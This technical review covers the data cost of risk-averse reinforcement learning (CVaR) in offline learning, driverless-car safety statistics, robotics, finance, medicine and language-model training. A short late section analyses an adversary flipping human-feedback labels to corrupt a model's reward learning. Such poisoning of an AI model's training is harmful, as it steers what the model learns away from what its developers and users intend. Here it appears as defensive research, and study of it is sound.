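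After 1.5 million real steps, Foffano and colleagues' agent scored 4,358 on a simulated walking robot, compared with 3,489 for a similar method that didn't sample bad outcomes more often. That method did slightly better on a hopping robot. When the researchers changed the robots' mass, ground friction or gravity, their agent usually did best, but its performance dropped in some tasks when the changes were extreme. They suspect that the model rarely generates trajectories so unlike its training data. The scores are averages, so they are weak evidence of how the agent performs in its worst episodes, and a model can't reliably generate a kind of accident that is missing from its training data.

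The designer also has to know which conditions might matter. Davar and colleagues point out that importance sampling requires knowing which way to shift the conditions, which can be unclear for a large portfolio of complex investments. CeSoR finds the direction itself, but only among the variables the designer included in the context. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) describes a more automatic approach for general CVaR problems. Its algorithm alternates between improving the decision and updating a second distribution that it uses to sample from the tail.

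Finding hard conditions also takes data if the agent has to try each candidate. In *Fast and Robust*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace most of these trials with a model that predicts which tasks will go badly, and choose a varied set of difficult ones. In their experiments, this made agents more robust and sometimes sped up learning. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) relates such selection to minimising CVaR over tasks instead of episodes. The two can differ, because a sampler that ranks roads by their average result would not select a road with a good average and a rare crash.

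An engineer with full control and the right variables still needs realistic simulated accidents. Importance sampling corrects for how often the engineer makes an accident happen, but not for errors in the simulator's natural accident rate or consequences. If the simulator's natural crash rate on route A is 0.05 and the true rate is 0.08, the estimated CVaR at α = 0.10 converges to 0 as more trips are simulated, while the true value is −6.

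## Learning a risk-averse policy from logged data

Some operators have no realistic simulator and cannot let a half-trained agent experiment on the job, but they may have records of how people or earlier systems did the work. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on such records alone. In *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) take this approach because early exploration can be prohibitively expensive, and they assume the data come from policies that were already safe.

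Logs collected under safe policies contain few dangerous episodes, and CVaR estimates depend on those episodes. A log of 10,000 episodes has 100 in the worst 1%. With returns between 0 and 1, that is just enough to estimate the CVaR at α = 0.01 to within about 0.1 for the policy that produced the log, but the agent has to evaluate other policies.

Suppose drivers took route A on 100 of 10,000 logged trips and route B on the rest, and about five of the trips on route A ended in crashes. The worst 1% of logged trips would then be those five crashes and 95 uneventful trips on route B. A new policy that takes route A 20% of the time would crash on about 1% of its trips, so its worst 1% would consist entirely of crashes, but the log has only about five crashes to learn from.

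### Estimating the tail of a new policy

Importance sampling can correct for the difference between the drivers and the new policy, but the large weights it needs here make the estimate noisy. Deliberately oversampling crashes gives each one a small weight, whereas each trip on route A in this log gets a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20, so the five crashes count as 100. The number of crashes varies by about √5 from one log to another, so the weighted count varies by about 45. It would vary by only 10 if the new policy had made the 10,000 trips itself.

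In longer episodes, the weights of the individual steps multiply. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* that if the new policy is deterministic, a single logged action that differs from the policy's gives the whole episode a weight of zero. The table shows how many of 10,000 episodes keep a nonzero weight if the operator's action matches the new policy's 90% of the time at each step.

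| Steps | Matching episodes | Weight of each | Matching episodes in the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 1.1 | 90 |
| 10 | 3,487 | 2.9 | 35 |
| 20 | 1,216 | 8.2 | 12 |
| 50 | 52 | 194 | 0.5 |

If the weights are unrelated to the returns, the number of episodes needed is the usual 1/(αε²) multiplied by the average squared weight. In this example, the average squared weight equals the weight of a matching episode. For α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that means about 82,000 episodes if each has 20 steps and 1.9 million if each has 50.

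Huang and colleagues' lower bound for CVaR is higher still, with 1/α² in place of 1/α. It cannot hold for every log, because if the new policy is the one that produced the log, every weight is 1 and 1/(αε²) episodes are enough. The higher bound fits logs in which the largest weights fall on the worst episodes. Careful operators can easily produce such logs, because they rarely take the actions that lead to those episodes.

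Huang and colleagues' doubly robust estimator uses a learned model of the environment to predict the return distribution, then uses the weighted episodes to correct the model's errors. A good model removes much of the noise caused by differences in actions, but not the noise from random rewards and transitions. In a cliff-walking task and a diabetes simulator, both with 200 steps, the estimator was more accurate than importance sampling alone. With very little data, the model on its own could be more accurate still. The logs in these tests mixed the new policy with random actions, so they probably contained more mistakes than a careful operator's log would. The tests also used risk levels far milder than 0.01.

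*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) describes a neural-network method that estimates the whole return distribution from as many samples as conventional methods need for the mean alone. The tail can still be harder to estimate than the mean, because an average error of ε over all quantiles can mean an error of ε/α in CVaR if the errors are concentrated in the worst fraction α.

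### Ignorance, chance and pessimism

The agent faces two kinds of uncertainty about route A. The first is chance, or aleatoric uncertainty. Even a driver who knows that 5% of trips end in a crash cannot tell which trip will be next. The second is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. After ten trips without a crash, the agent still does not know the crash rate. More data reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

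Even a risk-neutral agent has to account for uncertainty in its value estimates when it learns offline. If it picks the action with the highest estimated value, it will often pick one that looks good only because of a few lucky records. An online agent can correct the estimate by trying the action, which is why optimism works for CVaR-UCBVI. An offline agent can't, so the usual remedy is pessimism. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, the agent chooses the action with the highest lower confidence bound, so an action with few records needs a very high estimate to be chosen.

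A pessimistic agent needs more data if it is also risk-averse. Route A has a better mean than route B if A's crash rate is below 15%, but a better CVaR at α = 0.10 only if the rate is below 1.5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 15%, the agent needs 19 trips without a crash. For 1.5% it needs 199, which is again about 1/α times as many.

A pessimistic agent can perform about as well as any policy that the log covers well, even if the data on other policies are poor. Without pessimism, the agent would need good data on every policy it might consider. But a pessimistic agent will seldom recommend anything the log lacks. If no driver took route B, for example, the agent has no evidence that route B is safe.

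### Three early algorithms

Armengol Urpí and colleagues built O-RAAC, the first fully offline risk-averse algorithm. It keeps its actions close to the logged ones by learning a generative model of the operator's actions, sampling an action from that model and adding a limited adjustment. A second network learns the distribution of returns, and the algorithm trains the adjustment to raise the CVaR of that distribution.

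O-RAAC was tested on simulated robots with random penalties. One running robot lost 70 points with probability 0.1 at every step above a speed limit. Trained on data from a mediocre policy, O-RAAC reached a CVaR of 214 at α = 0.10, compared with 66 for a risk-neutral version and −55 for a version without imitation. O-RAAC and the risk-neutral version had similar average returns, at 331 and 341. This is good evidence that imitation matters, but the penalties were not rare, since a robot that stayed above the limit for all 200 steps would receive about 20 per episode.

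Imitation works less well if the log contains a lot of bad behaviour. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, instead lower the estimated return quantiles of actions that the log covers poorly. In their algorithm, CODAC, the penalty depends on

(p_new − p_log) / p_log,

where p_new is how often the policy in training takes the action and p_log is how often the log contains it in that state. If the new policy takes an action half the time and the log has it 1% of the time, the ratio is 49. If both take it half the time, the ratio is zero.

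For small problems, Ma and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty makes every estimated quantile, and therefore the estimated CVaR, a lower bound on its true value with high probability. The proof assumes that the density of returns never falls below some minimum, and the required penalty grows as that minimum shrinks. Density is usually low in the tails, and quantile estimates are more uncertain where returns are sparse, so *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for penalising some quantiles more than others.

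*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) presents 1R2R, an algorithm that uses one mechanism to handle both limited data and randomness in the environment. It trains several models of the environment on the log, and these tend to disagree where data are scarce. At each simulated step, 1R2R draws a set of possible next states from the models and continues from one of the worst. An action therefore looks bad if its outcomes are random or if the models disagree about them.

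If the predictions follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of σ_A from chance and σ_E from ignorance, the CVaR at α = 0.10 lies about

1.75 √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

below the mean, in units of value. With σ_A = 3 and σ_E = 4, the penalty is 8.8. Unlimited data would reduce it to 5.3. The approach is simple, but a single risk level then sets both how much the agent dislikes gambles and how far it trusts the log. An operator with a poor log who wants only mild risk aversion cannot choose the two separately. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises offline methods more generally for conflating these two kinds of uncertainty.

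The table compares the three algorithms by their CVaR at α = 0.10. The last column gives the best risk-neutral offline method in the same test.

| Task | Test by | O-RAAC | CODAC | 1R2R | Best risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point past a risky area | Ma and colleagues | −64.1 | −14.7 | Not tested | −43.4 |
| Walking a four-legged robot past a risky area | Ma and colleagues | −1,247 | −687 | Not tested | −847 |
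| Currency exchange | Rigter and colleagues | 0.0 | 67.6 | 64.0 | 55.0 |
| Simulated HIV treatment | Rigter and colleagues | 0.5 | 26.7 | 53.9 | 52.5 |

In the first task, the data was logged while training a risk-neutral agent that often crossed the risky area. O-RAAC imitated the crossings, but CODAC never entered that area during testing. CODAC's result shows that an offline agent can be more cautious than the agent that collected its data.

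The currency task shows a trade-off between average performance and performance in the worst cases. When Rigter and colleagues removed the pessimistic choice of next states, the average rose from 78.8 to 99.7, but CVaR fell from 64.0 to 31.4. In the HIV task, a risk-neutral method that is pessimistic about its model did almost as well as 1R2R, so that task may have mostly required guarding against uncertainty about the model.

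Optimising CVaR did not always improve it. On one dataset for a walking robot with random penalties, the risk-averse version of CODAC had a CVaR of 902, worse than the risk-neutral version (1,159) and an ordinary conservative method (1,344). Ma and colleagues suspect that noisy CVaR estimates made training unstable.

To get these results, Ma and colleagues and Rigter and colleagues both chose settings, such as the size of the penalty, by running trained policies in the environment. A real operator may be unable to do this and would then have to choose the settings from the log, which requires the difficult tail estimates described above.

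### Designs from 2025 and 2026

O-RAAC and CODAC train the agent to maximise CVaR afresh from each state, so Lim and Malik's objection that the resulting policy may not have the best static CVaR applies to both. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) addresses the static problem directly, online and offline, for a family of measures that includes CVaR. Its method first finds a suitable function of the total return, then optimises the policy for that function.

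Other work has improved how the agent generates actions. An operator's log may contain several good ways to handle the same situation, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and a simple policy network can learn a bad average of them. *RAMAC* (2025) uses a diffusion or flow model, which can represent each option separately, and trains it both to imitate the log and to raise CVaR. *RS-Diffuser* (2026) generates whole trajectories by diffusion and steers them towards a better CVaR at run time, so the operator can change the risk level without retraining.

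An operator can quickly change α from 0.10 to 0.01, but this adds no data about rare outcomes, so the accuracy of the estimate for the worst 1% is limited by the few episodes it is based on. Evaluation is also weak because existing offline benchmarks largely leave out tests of risk sensitivity, according to *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

### Guarantees for CVaR

Theorists measure how well a log covers the best policy with a concentrability coefficient, C*. For each state-action pair, they divide how often the best policy visits it by how often the log's policy does, and C* is the largest of these ratios. If the best policy brakes at a certain junction in 2% of episodes and the operators did so in 0.1%, C* is at least 20.

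Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, analysed pessimistic planning for both static and recursive risk. Their algorithms estimate a model from the log and subtract a penalty that shrinks with the square root of the number of records. For CVaR, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, their bounds imply that on the order of

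H⁴ S C* / (α²ε²)

episodes are enough. Poor coverage and risk aversion therefore multiply each other's cost.

It remains open whether the factor 1/α² is necessary. Wang, Lyu and colleagues give a general lower bound, but for CVaR it equals zero whenever α is below 1 − 1/(2H), because success is so rare in their hard problem that the worst α fraction of outcomes are all failures whatever the agent does. The earlier bandit argument still shows that a factor of 1/α is necessary, because an agent that is free to explore could have collected the same log itself.

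### The November 2026 result for entropic risk

Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, proved upper and lower bounds for the entropic measure. Their algorithm, ERM-VI-LCB, counts the transitions in the log to estimate the probabilities P̂ of the next states. It then repeats the update

V(s) = max{ 0, max over a of [ r(s, a) − (γ/β) log Σ P̂(s′|s, a) exp(−βV(s′)) − penalty(s, a) ] }

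until the values settle, and picks the best action in each state. An action that never appears in the log gets a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible return. For other actions, the penalty falls as the number of records grows.

A clipped version of C* measures coverage. It counts the best policy's share of time in any state and action as at most 1/S, where S is the number of states. Suppose there are 100 states, and the best policy spends 30% of its time taking one action in one state, but that state and action make up only 1% of the log. The ratio of the policy's share to the log's share is 30 without clipping and 1 with it. Clipping doesn't change the ratio for a state that the best policy rarely visits, so gaps in the data on rare emergencies still have their full effect on the measure.

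With c = |β|/(1 − γ) and C for the clipped coefficient, the lower bound for small ε is of order

S C (exp(c) + exp(−c) − 2) / ((1 − γ)β²ε²).

As β approaches zero, this becomes the known risk-neutral requirement, S C/((1 − γ)³ε²). Relative to that limit, the bound grows with c by the same factor as the October 2026 upper bound for a generative model. Here the factor is part of a lower bound, so no offline algorithm can avoid the exponential growth in the worst case. (The theorem's constant is about one in a million, so it establishes the growth much better than it predicts an actual number of samples.)

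The upper bound has the same exponential term but is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)d_min), where d_min is the smallest share of time that the best policy spends in any state. With 100 states and γ = 0.99, this factor is at least 10,000, and the bound gives no guarantee if the best policy never visits some state. The bound still improves on an earlier one for risk-averse agents, which contained exp(2c) and required the log to cover all policies.

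The penalty formula requires too much data for the guarantee to be practical. With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99, β = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and records divided evenly among all states and actions, each action needs about 3 billion records before its penalty drops below 1, the largest reward for a single step. Until then, the estimated value of every state is zero and the algorithm's choice of action is arbitrary. In the risk-neutral limit, the same formula requires about 12 million records per action. A practitioner would have to use a much smaller penalty, for which the guarantee is not proven.

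## How the data cost affects use in vehicles, robots, finance and medicine

An operator needs data both to train the agent to act cautiously and to show that the learned policy is safe enough to use. A simulator can supply the training data at almost no cost, but at least some of the safety evidence has to come from the real world, where harmful events happen at their natural rate. That rate varies widely between fields. A robot arm can drop hundreds of objects in a week, while a stock market may crash once in a decade.

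### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. After n clean trials, an observer can reject any p that makes this probability smaller than 5%. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

By the rule of three, n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. For a crash rate of 1.5%, the rule gives 3/0.015 = 200 trips, close to the 199 crash-free trips that an offline agent needed before choosing route A.

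Failures during the test raise the limit. With one failure in n trials it is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

The rule requires the same number of clean trials regardless of how the system was developed, whether it is a risk-averse agent, a risk-neutral agent or a hand-written program, although a safer system is more likely to complete them.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

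In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that a driverless car is at least that safe, a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. The confidence level matters a good deal. At 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, 64 million miles would be enough, and at 99% the figure is 422 million.

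A car exactly as safe as the average human driver has only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A developer should therefore expect some deaths and plan to count them. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. This number of deaths is close to the roughly 100 tail outcomes needed to estimate CVaR to within 0.1 at any risk level, because in both cases a count of x rare events fluctuates by about √x.

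The table gives the miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for three outcomes at 95% confidence. The last row is for a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, without any failure, a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
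| Show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The number of test miles needed depends heavily on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. Showing a death rate 5% below the human one would take 215 billion miles, whereas the same formula gives about 1.1 billion if the cars halve the rate. Both figures are optimistic because they treat the human rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars.

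### What driverless cars have shown so far

At the time, Google's experimental fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the 275 million in the first row of the table. But those miles probably include at least one death. The record of Waymo's year on Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January 2025. The human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault, so the fleet's count should too. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

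Waymo has said its vehicles drive over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months, and driving 8.8 billion takes about 42 years.

Less extreme outcomes give much clearer results. The table shows Waymo's comparison with human drivers in the same areas, in crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
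| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The last row implies about three serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. Three crashes are enough to show that Waymo's rate is much lower, because a large difference takes far less data to detect than a small one. If Waymo's true rate would produce 8.8 such crashes on average over this distance, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be only 2.5%, and even 8.8 is 85% below the human figure.

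The comparison relies on Waymo's own figures, although its methods have passed peer review. The human benchmark excludes freeways, the service areas get hardly any snow, and, according to Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a similar pattern in a smaller independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crash involvements and 81% fewer injury crashes, but in Austin, where there was little data, their rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

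Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so the matching human figure is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, not 1.9 crashes per million, according to the 2022 national data that Waymo cites. Similarly, Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of deaths per mile doesn't match a count of fatal crashes per vehicle. Their 275 million miles is therefore a rough guide to how much test driving is needed, not an exact threshold.

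Many crashes also have little to do with the robotaxi's policy. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. In January 2026, the journalist Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the overall question was still open. The arithmetic supports that view for deaths, but Waymo's record is already long enough to meet the RAND table's requirement for injuries, at least on the roads where it operates.

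These figures describe how safe one company's cars are, however the software learned to drive. They are not evidence for or against risk-averse objectives.

### The curse of rarity and accelerated testing

Because crashes are rare, training is harder as well as testing. In 2024, Liu and Feng called this the "curse of rarity". At the death rate of human driving, a batch of a million one-mile drives has about a 1% chance of containing a fatal crash. Nearly every batch therefore gives a learning algorithm no direct information about fatal crashes, and in the remaining batches one or two examples dominate the update. Crashes also vary with the positions and speeds of everything around the car, so a few dozen examples cover very little of what could go wrong.

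In 2023, Feng and co-authors described dense reinforcement learning, a way to speed up vehicle testing. It trains agents to control the traffic around the car under test, starting from a model of normal human driving fitted to recorded traffic. The method removes moments that could not lead to a crash and joins the remaining critical ones, so the network trains only on those. The network learns when another car should cut in or brake hard. Importance sampling then reweights the test results to estimate the crash rate in normal driving.

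Researchers tested a real automated car on physical test tracks, adding simulated vehicles to what it perceived. This made evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic. If that speed-up carried over in full to fatal crashes, 275 million miles of test driving would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000. However, the estimate can only be as accurate as the model of ordinary traffic.

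### Robots

The clearest use of risk-averse policies outside simulation is in robotics. Failures such as falls and dropped objects are common and usually cheap. Showing that a gripper breaks no more than once in 10,000 grasps takes about 30,000 grasps without a break. At ten seconds per grasp, one arm could finish in about 83 hours.

In 2024, Schneider and co-authors trained a four-legged robot to walk by combining PPO with a learned distribution of returns. A single parameter sets how cautious the robot is, and the operator can change it while the robot is running. The researchers trained the policy in simulation and then ran it on ANYmal, a real robot about the size of a large dog. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* also moved from simulation to hardware. Its policies differ in how strictly they limit CVaR, and the robot tries them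 in turn and keeps whichever gives the best returns on the current terrain. Finding that policy took under two minutes on a real Unitree Go2, a smaller four-legged robot. Choosing among a few trained policies needs very little real data because the training, which needs far more, has already taken place in simulation.

Bodnar and co-authors (2020) extended an existing Q-learning method for grasping from camera images so that it learned quantiles of the return. They tested settings from cautious to risk-seeking, both in simulation and on real arms. The policy for the real arms learned from stored records of physical grasps. Learning the distribution gave a higher grasping success rate than learning only the average, and took less data. The method was therefore worth using for ordinary performance, and it provided the tail estimate as a by-product.

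*Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (Patel and Ruszczyński, September 2026) tests its method only in simulation. An underwater robot moves on a grid, gathering information at some points and delivering it at others. It may be destroyed at any step, so a long journey with a large payload is risky. The method combines a neural network with the mini-batch measure from Ruszczyński's earlier work, the expected worst of N sampled next states. With N = 2, risk aversion requires only one extra simulated outcome per transition. Training took 8,000 episodes.

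Risk aversion therefore added little to the training required, and the main difficulty was getting the robot to learn at all. A network that chose every move did not find a workable policy in a feasible amount of training. Patel and Ruszczyński then let a standard shortest-path algorithm plan the routes and trained the network only to decide whether to collect or deliver next. They also replaced the raw map with ten features, such as the distance to the nearest delivery point. These features stay the same when the map is rotated or reflected, so the network doesn't have to learn each orientation separately. On new maps, the share of completed missions rose from 95% to 100%. The network also worked on a 12 × 12 grid after training on a 7 × 7 one.

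The table shows the average reward over 300 new environments, with the spread of below-average results in brackets.

| Policy | No destruction | 5% chance per step | 10% chance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, N = 1 | 229 (742) | 127 (211) | 38 (122) |
| Risk-averse, N = 2 | 220 (719) | 129 (186) | 52 (112) |
| Fixed threshold rule | 62 (805) | −67 (212) | −98 (119) |

At a 10% chance of destruction, the cautious policy had a 36% higher average than the risk-neutral policy and a smaller spread. Patel and Ruszczyński attribute this to the link between risk aversion and robustness, since a policy that prepares for unfavourable probabilities also performs better when the simulator's probabilities are wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The gain is 13.6 points, and the published spread implies a standard error of at least 14 for the risk-neutral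 average alone. Both policies faced the same environments, which may cancel some of the noise. The discount factor used in training already accounted for a 5% hazard, so only the 10% test had a higher hazard rate than the one used in training.

### Finance

A bank that sells an option can simulate as many price paths as it likes and train a network to hedge against the worst of them, so the number of samples needed is hardly a constraint. Buehler and co-authors popularized this approach in 2019 under the name "deep hedging". Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained their catastrophe-option networks on up to 400,000 paths of about three months each, the equivalent of 100,000 years of trading.

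Real history is much shorter. In the simulated market, about 2.5% of paths contain a price jump. Fifty years contain 200 three-month periods, so a market with that rate would produce about five jumps. After seeing exactly five, an analyst could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate lies between 0.8% and 5.8%. At α = 0.01, where the rate falls in that range changes what the network learns. If the rate is 0.8%, the worst 1% of paths could include every jump and some ordinary losses. If it is 5.8%, they would include only about the worst sixth of the jumps.

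Collecting more history does not solve the problem either, because the market of fifty years ago had different participants, instruments and rules. A test on recent prices is also weak evidence of how a method would perform in a crisis. Lim and Malik's option-trading test, for example, covered 2016 to 2019 and so ended just before the crash of March 2020.

Published evaluations of these agents mostly use simulated or recorded prices. Banks seldom disclose which models control live trades, so the absence of published examples is weak evidence that nobody uses these agents. A bank can limit its losses without estimating the tail precisely, by capping the size of a position or buying an option that pays out in a crash.

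### Medicine

Medical researchers can't simulate unlimited data as they can in finance, and failures do more harm than in robotics. They usually train treatment policies on patient records, which cover only the treatments doctors actually gave. The best-known example is the "AI Clinician" that Komorowski and co-authors described in 2018. It was trained on intensive-care records, with a risk-neutral objective, to recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

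Death is common in sepsis, where more than one patient in ten may die, but there is little data on patients whose whole treatment resembles what a new policy would choose. With 20 decisions per patient and 90% agreement at each, only about 12% of records match the policy throughout, as in the earlier table, or 2,400 out of 20,000. If none of those 2,400 patients had a certain severe drug reaction, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 800 on its rate. A reaction that affects one patient in 5,000 could easily be missing from these records.

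More records would help with this, but not with confounding. Doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients, often because of signs that the record does not contain, so a drug can look dangerous because the patients who received it were already worse off. A pessimistic or risk-averse algorithm will then avoid the drug. A larger database makes the biased estimate more precise without removing the bias, whereas a randomised trial can remove it. However, a trial of 300 patients with no severe events shows only that the rate of such events is below about 1%.

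No treatment policy learned through risk-averse reinforcement learning appears to have reached routine care. The published examples, such as the HIV and diabetes tasks, use simulated patients. A hospital that wanted to try such a policy would probably begin with two measures that work without a good estimate of the tail: letting the policy advise a doctor and rejecting any dose outside a fixed range.

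### Language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Generating a reply takes little compute, so it is practical to collect 1/α times as many samples. In 2024, Chaudhary and co-authors fine-tuned models to improve the CVaR of their replies in tests of sentiment and toxicity. Such tests often use prompts that tend to provoke bad replies, so failures are not rare.

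Very rare harms are difficult to score. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to one prompt in a million, and an automatic grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies. Three million replies would then include about three dangerous ones and 3,000 false alarms. If the model were trained on the 0.1% of replies that the grader scored worst, almost all of them would be harmless. The training might make the model more cautious without making it safer, and collecting more samples would not change the proportions.

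Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analysed wrong labels mathematically. In each of K episodes, their agent receives one comparison between its own trajectory and a fixed reference, and an adversary may reverse up to C of these judgements. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about kinds of behaviour it knows little about, because one false label can distort the reward estimate most there. When the agent already knows how the environment behaves, the main terms of the regret bound are

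(d/κ) · √(K/α) + (d/κ) · C/α,

where d is the number of reward features and κ measures how clearly people's choices reflect differences in reward. Honest statistical noise costs a factor of 1/√α, as in the earlier results for static CVaR, but false labels cost a factor of 1/α. An adversary can aim at exactly the trajectories to which CVaR gives the most weight.

The difference becomes clearer when C grows with the amount of data. If a fixed share f of labels is false, the average regret per episode is of order

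(d/κ) · [1/√(αK) + f/α].

More episodes shrink the first part but not the second. Moving from α = 1 to α = 0.05 therefore requires the share of false labels to be 20 times smaller for the same guarantee. At α = 0.01, an adversary who controls 1% of the labels could in principle mislabel the entire tail. Ordinary mistakes are more scattered and should do less damage.

Ni and Lai's algorithm had lower regret than an unweighted version under four kinds of attack. The theory assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features and, when the environment is unknown, that the set of states is finite. Large language models satisfy neither assumption, but the difference between missing data and wrong labels should still matter for them.

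### Is sample cost the main obstacle?

Simulators already provide nearly free training data in robotics and finance, and language models can generate their own, so the cost of data is not the main barrier to using risk-averse agents in these fields. They lack enough real events to check the simulator or the grader that scores a language model's output. Medicine comes closest to being limited by the cost of data, because developers there often cannot generate realistic data at all.

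A simulator shifts much of the need for real-world data from training to validation. Confirming that its fatal crash rate is right to within 20% takes about 96 real fatal crashes, the same number needed to measure the car's own rate. Engineers can try to avoid this by checking more frequent events and extrapolating, but Waymo's figures suggest that the extrapolation can be inaccurate. In the published benchmarks, human drivers have about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes. Applying that ratio to Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes predicts ten serious ones, while the published reduction in serious crashes implies about three. The extrapolation overstates the risk in this case, but nobody could have known that in advance.

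**Choice of risk level.** Operators must decide how cautious to be, however much data they have. At human levels of safety, about one ten-mile trip in nine million involves a death. At α = 0.01, the worst 1% of trips would include about 92,000 without a death for every fatal one, so delays and hard braking could dominate the objective unless the designer gave a death an enormous penalty. Lowering α to about one in ten million would focus the objective on fatal trips, but would require data similar in scale to the billions of miles in the RAND table. The penalties a designer assigns may matter more than the choice between CVaR and the mean.

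The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but the rate can change when the software does. If a company replaced its driving software every eight weeks, each version would cover about 32 million miles at Waymo's pace. If a version caused no deaths over that distance, the company could conclude only that its death rate is below 9.4 per 100 million miles, which is almost nine times the human rate. Serious crashes are a more useful measure because human drivers would have about seven over the same distance. For deaths, the company has to rely on evidence from earlier versions and argue that the new one behaves similarly.

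**Certification.** Approval often depends on more than crash data. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that US federal vehicle standards do not cover automated driving, so a car could comply with all of them and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall". Adding a driving test would not be enough because, as RAND researchers have explained, it can demonstrate basic skills but not safety performance. Waymo bases its release decisions on a safety case, a structured argument supported by several kinds of evidence, and later checks it against crash statistics. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), early release might help the technology improve and save more lives in the long run than waiting for certainty, but crashes by unfinished cars could provoke a public backlash that ends the industry.

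**Simpler alternatives.** A rule can sometimes prevent a disaster that an agent would need thousands of examples to learn about. A car that always keeps enough distance to stop needs data on its brakes but not on fatal collisions. In Patel and Ruszczyński's study, the route planner never entered an obstacle. This advantage applies to limits on quantities an operator can measure directly, such as speed, distance, dose or position size. A constraint that the probability of a crash must stay below one in a million needs no less data than a risk-averse objective, because someone still has to estimate that probability. Rules also cover only the hazards their designers thought of, and a crude rule can perform badly. The fixed threshold in the underwater task was meant to be conservative, but it had the lowest average reward in every condition.

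The table compares the fields. The amounts of data needed are for checking a finished policy.

| Field | Rate of the feared event | Data obtainable | Data needed | Workaround | Use outside simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | One death per 92 million miles for human drivers | Over 4 million driverless miles a week at Waymo | 275 million miles without a death; 8.8 billion to measure the rate to within 20% | Accelerated tests; less severe crashes as evidence | Robotaxis in several cities, though not as a test of tail objectives |
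| Robots | Falls and failed grasps are common | Nearly unlimited simulation; thousands of real trials | 3,000 clean trials for a rate below one in 1,000 | Training in simulation; conventional planners | Walking robots and grasping arms |
| Finance | Perhaps one crisis a decade | Unlimited simulated paths; about five crises in 50 years | About 100 crises to measure the rate to within 20% | Extreme value theory; position limits | Tests on recorded prices; live use seldom disclosed |
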